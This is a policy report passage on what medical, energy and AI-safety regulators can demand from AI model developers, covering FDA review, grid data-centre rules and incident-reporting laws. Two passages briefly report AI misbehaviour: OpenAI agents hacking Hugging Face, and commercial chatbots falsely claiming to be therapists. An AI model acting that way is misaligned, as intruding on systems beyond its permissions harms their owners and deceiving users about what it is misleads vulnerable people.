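The risk of attack is also a reason not to copy the Fed's new openness in full. The ECB published only general findings from its cyber test, and Baudino expects authorities to disclose little about such tests because the details could help attackers. An authority could safely publish the share of banks that had rehearsed a switch to another model, but it should be much more careful about naming the provider whose failure would stop the most payments.

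## What do health regulators ask about the model inside a medical product?

The FDA can keep a medical product off the US market until the manufacturer answers its questions, so manufacturers have a strong reason to get facts from their suppliers. But the FDA reviews a product for a stated purpose, so it asks about the AI model inside only as far as the model affects that product. If nobody sells the model for a medical purpose, the FDA usually asks nothing about it.

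### A review that starts from the purpose

Software is a medical device under US law if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The manufacturer states an intended use, such as finding signs of stroke on adults' head scans, and the FDA judges whether the product is safe and effective for that use. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) notes that riskier devices face more rigorous testing, and that the FDA may choose not to enforce its rules on low-risk ones. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

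A general-purpose chatbot has no such intended use. Its developer offers it for writing, coding and many other tasks, so the FDA doesn't review it, even though patients ask it about chest pain and doctors ask it about doses. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users said they had used one for mental health. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, a researcher said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

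Companies that sell health products can also stay outside review by carefully choosing the products' intended purpose. In 2024 Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users wellness recommendations, and said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA first. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

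The FDA is considering judging AI-enabled medical products by what they do, not only by how they are labeled. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper outlines a grid that rates a product's function by how far it directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice on treating poison ivy would rank low, and advice on adjusting insulin would rank high. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the insulin advice less directive. The FDA would also consider where a conversation might realistically lead, since a chat can start with general information and end with instructions.

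But the grid applies only to functions that are already medical devices, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't say which generative AI functions those are. Relying on the seller's stated purpose worked well for single-purpose products such as glucose meters, but it works badly for a product that will answer almost any question. Only the developer knows how many of the questions users ask it are medical.

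### Software that advises doctors

In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps doctors make decisions from the definition of a medical device, provided it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

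A tool that reads a patient's notes and lists treatment options from published guidelines may qualify. Tools that read the patient's scans or advise patients directly do not. Language models only partly meet the last condition, because a doctor can check a guideline the model cites but not how the model weighed it against the patient's other illnesses.

The FDA revised its interpretation of the four conditions on 6 January 2026 in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version. The FDA now generally leaves alone a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. It also revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products the same day.

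Lawyers disagree about how much changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation, because the FDA kept many of its existing policies. Both can be right, since a modest change in interpretation may let a fair number of products avoid review. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, object that the FDA skipped public comment. They also note that neither FDA document specifically mentions AI, although the commissioner presented them as promoting AI innovation.

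When a product no longer counts as a medical device, the FDA no longer has it on file and loses a chance to learn whether the manufacturer built it on a popular model.

### What the FDA asks about an AI device

The fullest list of questions is in the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the device and its users, and explain how they managed their data, developed the model and tested the result. Manufacturers should also assess the risks, explain the device's limits to users and, where appropriate, plan to monitor its performance after sale. The FDA wants evidence on whether the device benefits patients similarly across race, ethnicity, sex and age. The draft includes a sample model card for summarising this information.

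The guidance is still a draft. The FDA's website listed it as "Not for implementation" in July 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the final version on the lower-priority list, to be published "as resources permit". Even a final version would not bind manufacturers. But an FDA reviewer can ask for the same facts to decide whether a particular device is safe, and the manufacturer has to satisfy the reviewer somehow before it can sell the device.

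The FDA has finished its guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application for each, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. The plans suit a manufacturer that retrains its own model on new scans every six months, but they are harder to write when another company decides what will change and when.

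### A diagnostic aid on somebody else's model

In 2024 the consultancy Innolitics published a response it had received from the FDA to one of its proposals. Innolitics wanted to use Llama 2, a language model that Meta lets others download, in software that reads the labels on CT scans to tell whether the patient had received a contrast agent. A second AI tool would examine the images. Innolitics had trained neither model, and it proposed to test the software on 200 scans from four institutions.

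According to Innolitics' *Foundation Models (LLM, LAM, LVM, LxM) and FDA Clearance* (2024), the FDA said 200 scans were too few. It asked how the models worked, how their developers had trained them, and how the data broke down by patient group and scanner type. It preferred a "frozen/locked" model and warned that a device without one would be much harder to test. It also admitted it didn't yet have clear criteria for language models.

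The arithmetic that banks can use for clean test results explains the objection to 200 scans. Suppose 12 of the scans, or 6%, come from patients in one ethnic group. If the software gets all 12 right, the upper limit on its error rate for that group is about 22%. If it gets all 200 right, the upper limit on its overall error rate is about 1.5%. A device could therefore do very well overall while the manufacturer knew almost nothing about how well it worked for some patients.

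Innolitics could freeze Llama 2 because it had its own copy. Many manufacturers will instead want a more capable model that runs on its developer's computers. For example, a manufacturer's product might send a chest X-ray and the patient's notes to such a model, then show the doctor a list of possible diagnoses.

| What the FDA wants to know | What the manufacturer can answer | What only the developer can fully answer |
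|---|---|---|
| How the product works | Its intended use, instructions to the model and safeguards | The model's design and built-in refusals |
| What data went into it | The scans and notes used to adapt and test the product | What the model trained on, and whether that included the test scans |
| How well it serves each patient group | Results on its own test patients | Which groups were scarce in the training data |
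| How it performs after sale | Complaints and repeated tests | Similar failures at other customers |
| What will change | Updates to its own software | When the model will change, what will change and how long the old version will run |

The manufacturer can work around some of the gaps. It can test on recent, unpublished scans, which are unlikely to be in the model's training data, and recruit more patients from the groups it is worried about. These tests may be more useful to the FDA than the developer's general scores, because the agency wants to judge the finished product. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the manufacturer's instructions, safeguards and screen design all affect performance, so good results for the model alone are unlikely to prove that the device works.

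Suppose the developer then announces that it will replace the model in 60 days. The manufacturer has to test its product with the new version and decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, the product generally needs a new clearance. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions. The manufacturer would probably have to suspend the product unless the developer agreed to keep the old model running.

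A change control plan might help. The manufacturer can't describe a future model it knows nothing about, but it could promise to adopt the model only if the product passed the original tests again. The FDA is considering such repeat testing. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) cautions that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify fully in advance. The FDA hasn't decided how much control it wants over these changes. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), its options range from a record in the manufacturer's own files to FDA authorisation before the change.

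An unannounced change is worse, because the manufacturer may not know it needs to test the product again. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a fixed test every night, but this would catch only changes that alter the model's output on the test cases. A contract that fixes the model version would be more reliable, if the developer will sign it.

The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps manufacturers through FDA review, favours this trade. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but been reluctant to make them. She adds that current quality rules require new testing when a manufacturer changes its design, but generative AI may drift without any distinct change. For products that run on a developer's model, the trade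 would make the developer's notices more important, because monitoring would have to catch problems that earlier testing used to catch.

### Confidential files that the manufacturer never sees

The FDA has long been able to review a supplier's secrets without revealing them to the manufacturer. A supplier of a special plastic, for example, can send the FDA its formula in a device master file, then give each manufacturer a letter that authorises the FDA to consult the file when it reviews that manufacturer's product.

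The existing rules, which the FDA sets out in *Master Files*, don't prescribe what a file must contain, but the agency won't accept one that lacks substance or contains no plausible trade secrets. Genuine trade secrets are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The supplier must notify its customers before it changes its product, and it can't withdraw its authorisation once the FDA has approved a customer's application. The FDA may also inspect the supplier's facilities.

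The FDA's suggested voluntary scheme for AI developers would use the same programme. A developer's file could describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures and its results on medical tests for different patient groups. The developer could also commit in the file to giving notice of updates. The file would not count as approval of the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product was safe.

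Dozens of manufacturers may build on the same model. With a single file, the model's developer would not have to negotiate disclosure with each of them, and the FDA would get one consistent account instead of dozens of partial ones.

The obligations fit AI developers less well. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares the idea to a drug company's supplier of gel capsules, which may want to keep its ingredients secret. But a capsule recipe can stay the same for years, while a developer may replace its model several times in that period. A developer that gets little of its revenue from medicine may not want to promise notice of every change or risk an inspection. The FDA doubts that developers have enough incentive to accept these obligations.

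The manufacturer has to answer for a product whose known weaknesses may be described in the developer's confidential file, which it can't read. The FDA can refuse clearance over what it reads in the file, but the manufacturer would design a safer product if it knew which weaknesses to guard against. A developer should therefore tell manufacturers directly about known failures and planned changes, and keep the confidential file for real secrets such as the model's design.

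There is no public evidence that a developer of a general-purpose model has submitted such a file, although a confidential one could exist. The FDA suggested the programme to Innolitics in 2024 for software that other manufacturers might use as a component, so developers can try it without waiting for a new policy.

The August paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that medical provider groups want technology companies, not doctors, to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies that make the tools are best placed to evaluate them. A manufacturer is best placed to evaluate its own software, but it may know little more than the hospital about the underlying model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members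 include model developers, supports rating devices by risk in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but doesn't want the FDA's grid to become a new classification system. It asks the FDA to set evaluation standards with industry. Covington warns that formal policy may be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance came years later.

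### The health-records rule

Hospitals get some facts about AI tools through a separate rule, which the US health department's technology office finalized in late 2023. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified electronic health-record software have had to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply with it. These include the tool's purpose, the data used to develop it, tests of its accuracy and fairness, and the plan for updating it. The rule can cover tools that the FDA doesn't regulate as devices.

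Hospital staff can read source attributes, while only the FDA can read a master file. But the electronic health record company must provide the attributes, and if it built a tool on a developer's model, it can describe the training data only as well as the developer has described it. The rule also doesn't require the company to provide attributes for tools that a hospital buys from someone else.

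In December 2025 the office proposed removing the source-attribute requirement as part of a wider cut in its rules for health-record software. Companies would have less paperwork. Large hospitals could still demand the facts in their contracts, but small ones would have less bargaining power and fewer people to study the answers. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports that the American Hospital Association has told the FDA that smaller and rural hospitals may lack the staff to manage complex AI systems. A short standard disclosure is most useful to those hospitals, so shortening the list would be better than abolishing it.

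### Britain's trials and European law

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has been working through similar problems with manufacturers since 2024 in a scheme called the AI Airlock. Manufacturers try out ways of testing and monitoring their products under its supervision, but taking part doesn't earn them approval. In the pilot, Philips worked on software that drafts the summary of a radiology report, and Automedica, a small company, worked on an assistant that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. Newton's Tree worked on a service that monitors hospitals' AI tools for declining performance.

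The pilot concentrated on invented statements in generated text, explanations that clinicians can use, and monitoring after sale. Manufacturers and hospitals can do a lot on all three without the developer's help. For instance, they can check a drafted summary against the original report, whichever model wrote the summary. The scheme gives the MHRA no new power to question a developer, so it is better at showing how to test a product than at finding out what will change inside it.

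EU law also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. The notified body must also approve changes to a certified device that could affect its safety or performance. Notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers and, where appropriate, to their suppliers. In principle they could visit an AI developer, whereas the FDA receives a master file only if the developer volunteers one. But the EU law dates from 2017 and doesn't mention general-purpose models, so a developer could dispute that it counts as a supplier.

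### Who counts the hospitals?

All these reviews assess whether a single product is safe. Many safe products may still stop working at the same time if they share a model, and no US agency appears to be responsible for counting the hospitals that depend on each model.

The FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, doesn't name the model inside each device, and other records provide little more information. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* found that by May 2026 only two of the FDA's published 510(k) summaries used the term "foundation model", both for Aidoc products.

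It is unclear how many authorised devices use generative AI. In September 2026 a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Yet according to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc had announced in June that the FDA had cleared what the company called the first medical software with patient-facing language models. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational interface around a fixed medical protocol, so the FDA may not count it as generative AI. The label hardly matters for judging exposure, because the product could still fail if its language model became unavailable.

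Master files could give the FDA part of the count as a side effect. Each authorisation letter names the manufacturer and usually the device, so a developer's file would show which products under review relied on its model. To count the hospitals using the model, the FDA would also need their names, which the manufacturers have. Sales totals wouldn't be enough. If the letters named twelve devices, each with 300 hospital customers, the model might be in 300 hospitals that use all twelve, or in 3,600 that use one each.

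Asking every manufacturer which outside model its product uses would be a simpler start. Someone would still have to survey hospitals about exempt decision aids and other tools the FDA doesn't review. Neither method would detect doctors who check doses with a chatbot on a personal phone. Their hospitals may not know about it, and only the chatbot's developer has records that could show how common it is.

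## What do energy and other infrastructure regulators need from developers?

Infrastructure regulators need AI developers to warn them of new attack abilities and tell them about the AI inside equipment. They also need to know how much electricity data centres will use and how the centres react to faults on the grid. US electricity regulators may soon be able to demand this data-centre information from some developers, because large data centres are customers of the grid. They have no such authority over a company just because it trains a model.

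### Who can give orders

US federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water and communications. Nine federal departments and agencies lead efforts to protect them, with the Department of Energy responsible for energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water. They assess risks and advise companies, but this role doesn't by itself let them give companies orders. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates this work across sectors. It can order federal civilian agencies to fix a security flaw, but it can usually only advise private utilities. It has also been short of staff, though Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported in September that it was about to fill the gaps.

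Binding rules mostly come from other bodies, and some sectors have few. In electricity, the non-profit North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. A utility that breaks one can face a fine of more than $1 million a day. State commissions regulate many utilities' prices, so they influence how much those utilities can spend on security.

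Water has much weaker cyber security rules than electricity. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check water systems' cyber security during routine inspections. Several states and water associations sued, and the EPA withdrew the policy that October. If a developer warned NERC and the EPA about the same model, NERC could make electric utilities report what they were doing about it, while the EPA would mostly have to pass on the warning and rely on water systems to act voluntarily.

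### Assessing AI risk sector by sector

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that gave the lead agencies 90 days to assess AI risks in their sectors and told them to repeat the assessment every year. They submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections. CISA suggested three kinds of risk to consider: attackers who use AI, attacks on AI systems, and AI that fails because of poor design. The assessments could therefore cover outsiders' use of AI as well as the sector's own.

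The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the assessments against six steps. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) gives these results:

| Step | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify possible risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
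| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match those ways to particular risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Only one assessment estimated how likely a threat was to succeed. Most described how much harm a threat could do, but none measured likelihood and harm together. An agency could therefore list an AI-assisted attack on a dam beside a faulty maintenance forecast without showing which risk to spend money on first.

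The agencies blamed the short deadline and a lack of data. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, hadn't asked for likelihood in its template either. Nearly all the agencies consulted councils of their sector's owners and operators, who know their own equipment but generally not what an unreleased model can do. Developers' test results would have helped with part of the likelihood estimate, because they show whether a model can carry out an attack but not how many attackers would try.

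President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the month the second round was due. GAO had recommended that DHS fix its template, and DHS had agreed, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in February 2026. DHS said the government had paused work under a related memorandum on infrastructure security while it reviewed its policy, and estimated that the template would be fixed by 31 March 2027. If DHS meets that date, the agencies will get a template that fully covers likelihood more than three years after their first assessments.

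### Warning of attacks on equipment that is slow to repair

Utilities depend on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as valves, pumps and circuit breakers. Attackers increasingly target it, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a notice from the water sector's centre for sharing threat information. A bank can often restart a server overnight, but a power company may have to wait for the manufacturer to test a patch and then stop a turbine to update its controller. Some controllers stay in service for decades, long after the manufacturer stops issuing patches.

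NERC requires utilities to check at least every 35 days whether new security patches apply to their more important systems. They then have another 35 days to install the patches or write a plan for limiting the risk. A utility can therefore obey the rules and still have a known flaw open ten weeks after the patch came out. The European Systemic Risk Board says an attacker with a current AI model may need less than a day to exploit such a flaw. Shorter deadlines would help only up to a point, because rushed patches are as risky for utilities as they are for banks.

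Early warning is therefore more useful to a utility than to a bank. A utility can't replace its controllers in six weeks, but it can cut unnecessary remote connections, separate the control network from the office network and rehearse running the plant by hand. Its regulator would need the model's release date and two kinds of test result to decide whether this disruption is justified. The first would show whether the model can get from an office network into a control network. The second would show whether it can do harm once there, which takes knowledge of the plant, such as which pump to stop, as well as skill at breaking in.

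The regulator would also want to know which makes of equipment the model had found flaws in, so it could alert the equipment's owners. Few small utilities could find this out themselves when a developer limits access to a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos.

NERC can already pass on such a warning by sending utilities an alert and requiring them to report how they have responded. It did this in May 2026 over the growth of data centres. Utilities had to acknowledge that alert by 11 May and report on their work by 3 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). NERC could do the same for a new model if a developer or a government tester told it enough to write the alert.

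Industry also wants to keep the voluntary channels for sharing information. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators had asked Congress to renew the law for another ten years.

### AI that helps run the equipment

A power company might use AI to spot a failing transformer, and a water company might use it to set chemical doses. Many of these are small models that an equipment maker trained for a single job, so a company such as OpenAI has nothing to tell regulators about them. Regulators need information from developers of general-purpose models when an equipment maker builds on one, for example to let engineers query a control system in plain English.

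In December 2025 CISA and security agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which encourages operators to ask vendors how their products use AI and advises against letting language models make safety decisions. The risks it lists include AI that bypasses a safety process and drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change. For example, a model that learned to set pump speeds when the pumps were new may set them wrongly once the pumps have worn.

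An operator can detect drift on its own by comparing the model's predictions with its sensor readings. It can also limit the damage with safeguards such as a mechanical relief valve, which opens at the right pressure whatever the model recommends. But it needs the vendor to explain whether the product relies on an outside model, whether it works without an internet connection and how to turn the AI off. The vendor needs the developer to give notice of changes and describe known failures. The guidance is voluntary for operators, vendors and developers.

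Electricity also has a mandatory supply-chain standard, CIP-013, which took effect in 2020. It requires utilities to have a plan for managing security risks when they buy equipment and software for their more important control systems. The plan must cover how vendors will tell the utility about security incidents and known vulnerabilities in their products, and how the utility will check that software is genuine and unaltered.

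The standard binds only utilities, so it affects AI developers only through utilities' purchasing. It expressly excludes contract terms and vendors' performance. A utility that followed its plan and asked a developer for notice of vulnerabilities could therefore comply even if the developer refused. NERC's security rules also focus on systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A model that adjusts voltage might count, but one that schedules next month's maintenance probably wouldn't.

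The standard also suits ordinary software better than hosted AI. A utility can check that a downloaded patch is genuine, but it receives nothing to check when a developer changes a model on the developer's own servers. It is also unclear whether a model's tendency to give bad advice about an electrical transformer counts as a "vulnerability". NERC could partly fill this gap by adding notice of model changes to what a utility's plan must cover.

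### The developer as a power customer

Grid planners must decide years ahead which power stations and lines the grid will need. NERC told federal regulators that US demand was growing faster than at any time in the previous two decades, and its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) notes that data centres are particularly hard to forecast. One reason is that a company may approach several utilities about the same project, and the utilities may not know this. If it asks three utilities for 500 megawatts (MW) each but intends to build only one site, they may plan for a total of 1,500 MW, and other customers may end up paying for capacity nobody uses.

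Planners also need to know how a data centre will respond to a grid fault. At about 7pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The line's controls repeatedly tried to switch it back on, which is normal because many faults clear by themselves. Nearby data centres experienced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The grid's own protection worked properly, but data-centre demand fell by about 1,500 MW.

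NERC's review of the event, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, traces most of the loss to a setting inside the data centres. Their batteries take over during a voltage dip, and many sites switch back to the grid moments later. But some sites count the dips and, after three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then left the grid and stayed off for hours.

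A sudden loss of customers can destabilise a grid because the power stations are then producing too much, which pushes up frequency and voltage. In this case voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators brought it down without serious trouble. Each owner had a good reason to protect its computers, but the grid's operators hadn't expected so many sites to disconnect at once. NERC learned about the setting from the owners afterwards.

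A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. After another line failed in Northern Virginia, data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect, according to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM put the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4% of demand on its system. It balanced supply and demand again in nine minutes, within the 30 that NERC allows. A PJM manager said the data centres were too sensitive and shouldn't have disconnected.

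NERC had been working on the problem since August 2024, when it set up a task force on large loads, and it issued an alert about them in September 2025. Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* describes NERC's April 2026 proposal to make large data centres, starting at 20 MW, register and follow its standards. Six days before the July event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file its first mandatory standards for such sites by 31 December.

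The standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). By then the registration threshold had risen to 50 MW for sites with a high-voltage connection (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), so ten separate 40 MW sites could drop 400 MW together without any of them having to register. NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), but they aren't binding until FERC approves them.

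Under the August draft, as described in *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a site's owner would have to tell grid planners which settings make the site disconnect, how it recovers, how much of it is computing equipment, and what that equipment is for. The owner would also have to update this information at least every 13 months, install recorders that show what happened in a fault, and obey the grid operator's instructions. Planners would then learn about a setting like the one in Virginia. But PJM does not expect rules on how large a disturbance a site must tolerate until 2027. NERC's working group also plans to propose that sites report unexpected disconnections and investigate the causes.

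These standards would apply to an AI developer that owns or operates a large enough data centre. If the developer rents one, the standards apply to the companies that own and operate it, and they may have to ask the developer what the computers will be doing. They need to know because thousands of chips training a model can start and pause together, so electricity demand may swing within seconds, whereas demand at a site that answers users' questions tends to follow the users' daily routines. Developers may want to keep this information confidential, since it could reveal when they are training a new model. None of the standards requires information about what that model can do.

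### Incident reporting laws

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many US companies to report serious incidents to CISA once CISA's rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline to finish it. It sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, while other organisations may report voluntarily. CISA introduced a more detailed form in November, but the changes Mascellino describes don't include a question about whether the attacker used AI.

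The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, water and digital infrastructure. National governments had to put it into law by October 2024, but many were late. Britain has had similar rules since 2018. In November 2025 its government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to extend them to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical.

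| Law | Reporting deadlines | How it could reach an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US, rule pending) | 72 hours for a serious incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | As a large company in the information technology sector |
| NIS2 (EU) | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | As a provider of cloud or data-centre services |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Britain, as introduced) | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 hours | As a cloud or data-centre provider, or as a designated supplier |

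CISA's 2024 proposal would cover most companies above a certain size in any of the 16 sectors, so it would probably cover the leading AI developers. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, and the final rule may have one. But even a covered developer would report only incidents that it suffers itself. When an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report under such a rule because Hugging Face was the victim. If a criminal used a developer's model to attack a power company, the company would report the attack, possibly without knowing that a model was involved. The developer might have evidence of the model's use in its logs but no duty under CIRCIA to tell CISA.

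NIS2 doesn't list AI developers as a category, but a developer that sells access to its models over the internet may count as a cloud provider because the directive defines cloud services broadly. The developer could dispute this. If it does count, it must secure its service and report serious disruptions, but it wouldn't have to report that its next model was better at breaking into control systems. NIS2 also requires utilities to manage the security of their direct suppliers, which leaves them to negotiate with a developer much as banks do.

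The British bill, as introduced, gives regulators a more direct route by letting them designate a supplier if an incident there could disrupt an essential service and significantly affect the economy or daily life. The supplier must provide its goods or services directly to a company the rules already cover. A regulator could therefore designate a developer if a water company bought its model directly and couldn't run safely without it. If the same model were built into a pump maker's software, the regulator could designate the pump maker but would have to rely on it to question the developer.

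## What must AI developers already report to governments, and does it reach sector regulators?

Three laws require AI developers to report to a government because they train powerful models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The reports go to an emergency-management office in California, a financial regulator in New York and the Commission in the EU. These bodies may pass some of what they learn to a bank, medical or energy regulator, but they seldom have to. Reports under the two state laws also mainly concern catastrophes, while sector regulators mostly deal with smaller failures and attacks.

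### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report by the time it releases a new model, giving the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A bank supervisor can read this on the developer's website, but perhaps not until the day of release, which is too late to order repairs in advance.

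Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many companies promised to act "as appropriate", which leaves a regulator little to check. The scores measure only written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised.

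A developer must confidentially report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

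The summaries may be the most useful part of the law for a sector regulator, because they can cover unreleased models. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly copies of an unreleased research model, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). But a developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made, and only the parts that concern catastrophic risk.

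### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions. But developers must report incidents much sooner than in California, within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or having good reason to believe so. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a developer that has already warned the police must still report to the state.

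Large developers must also register. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires them to name their main owners and three contacts who will answer inquiries about the law from the new state office "or other governmental entities". This would help other regulators modestly by telling them whom to call, but the office would have to share the details, because the public list of registered developers will leave the contacts out.

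The office has broader power to write rules than California's does. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1429* (2026), it may consider further reporting requirements if they serve the law's purpose of safety and transparency. It could plausibly ask for more detail about cyberattack tests. It would have a weaker case for asking how many banks use each model, because a developer could argue that this has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

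New York has only just begun to build the office. It made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened registration on 10 November. *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) reports that a research centre at Binghamton will help the office review developers' frameworks. Illinois will have a similar law from 2027, with independent audits.

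### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may therefore learn that a model exists well before its release, but not necessarily what it can do.

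Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show compliance, explains these duties in more detail. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model, including test results, by the time they release the model. They also supply their unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026).

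The Code sets the deadline for a developer's first incident report according to the type of harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Some information also goes to companies that build products on a model. Signatories must send them documentation within 14 days of a request, so a maker of fraud-screening software or a diagnostic aid can learn about the model's design and the kind of data used to train it. A banking or medical regulator could then ask the maker for those documents. The documents don't have to include the developer's tests of how well the model can attack computer networks.

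| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
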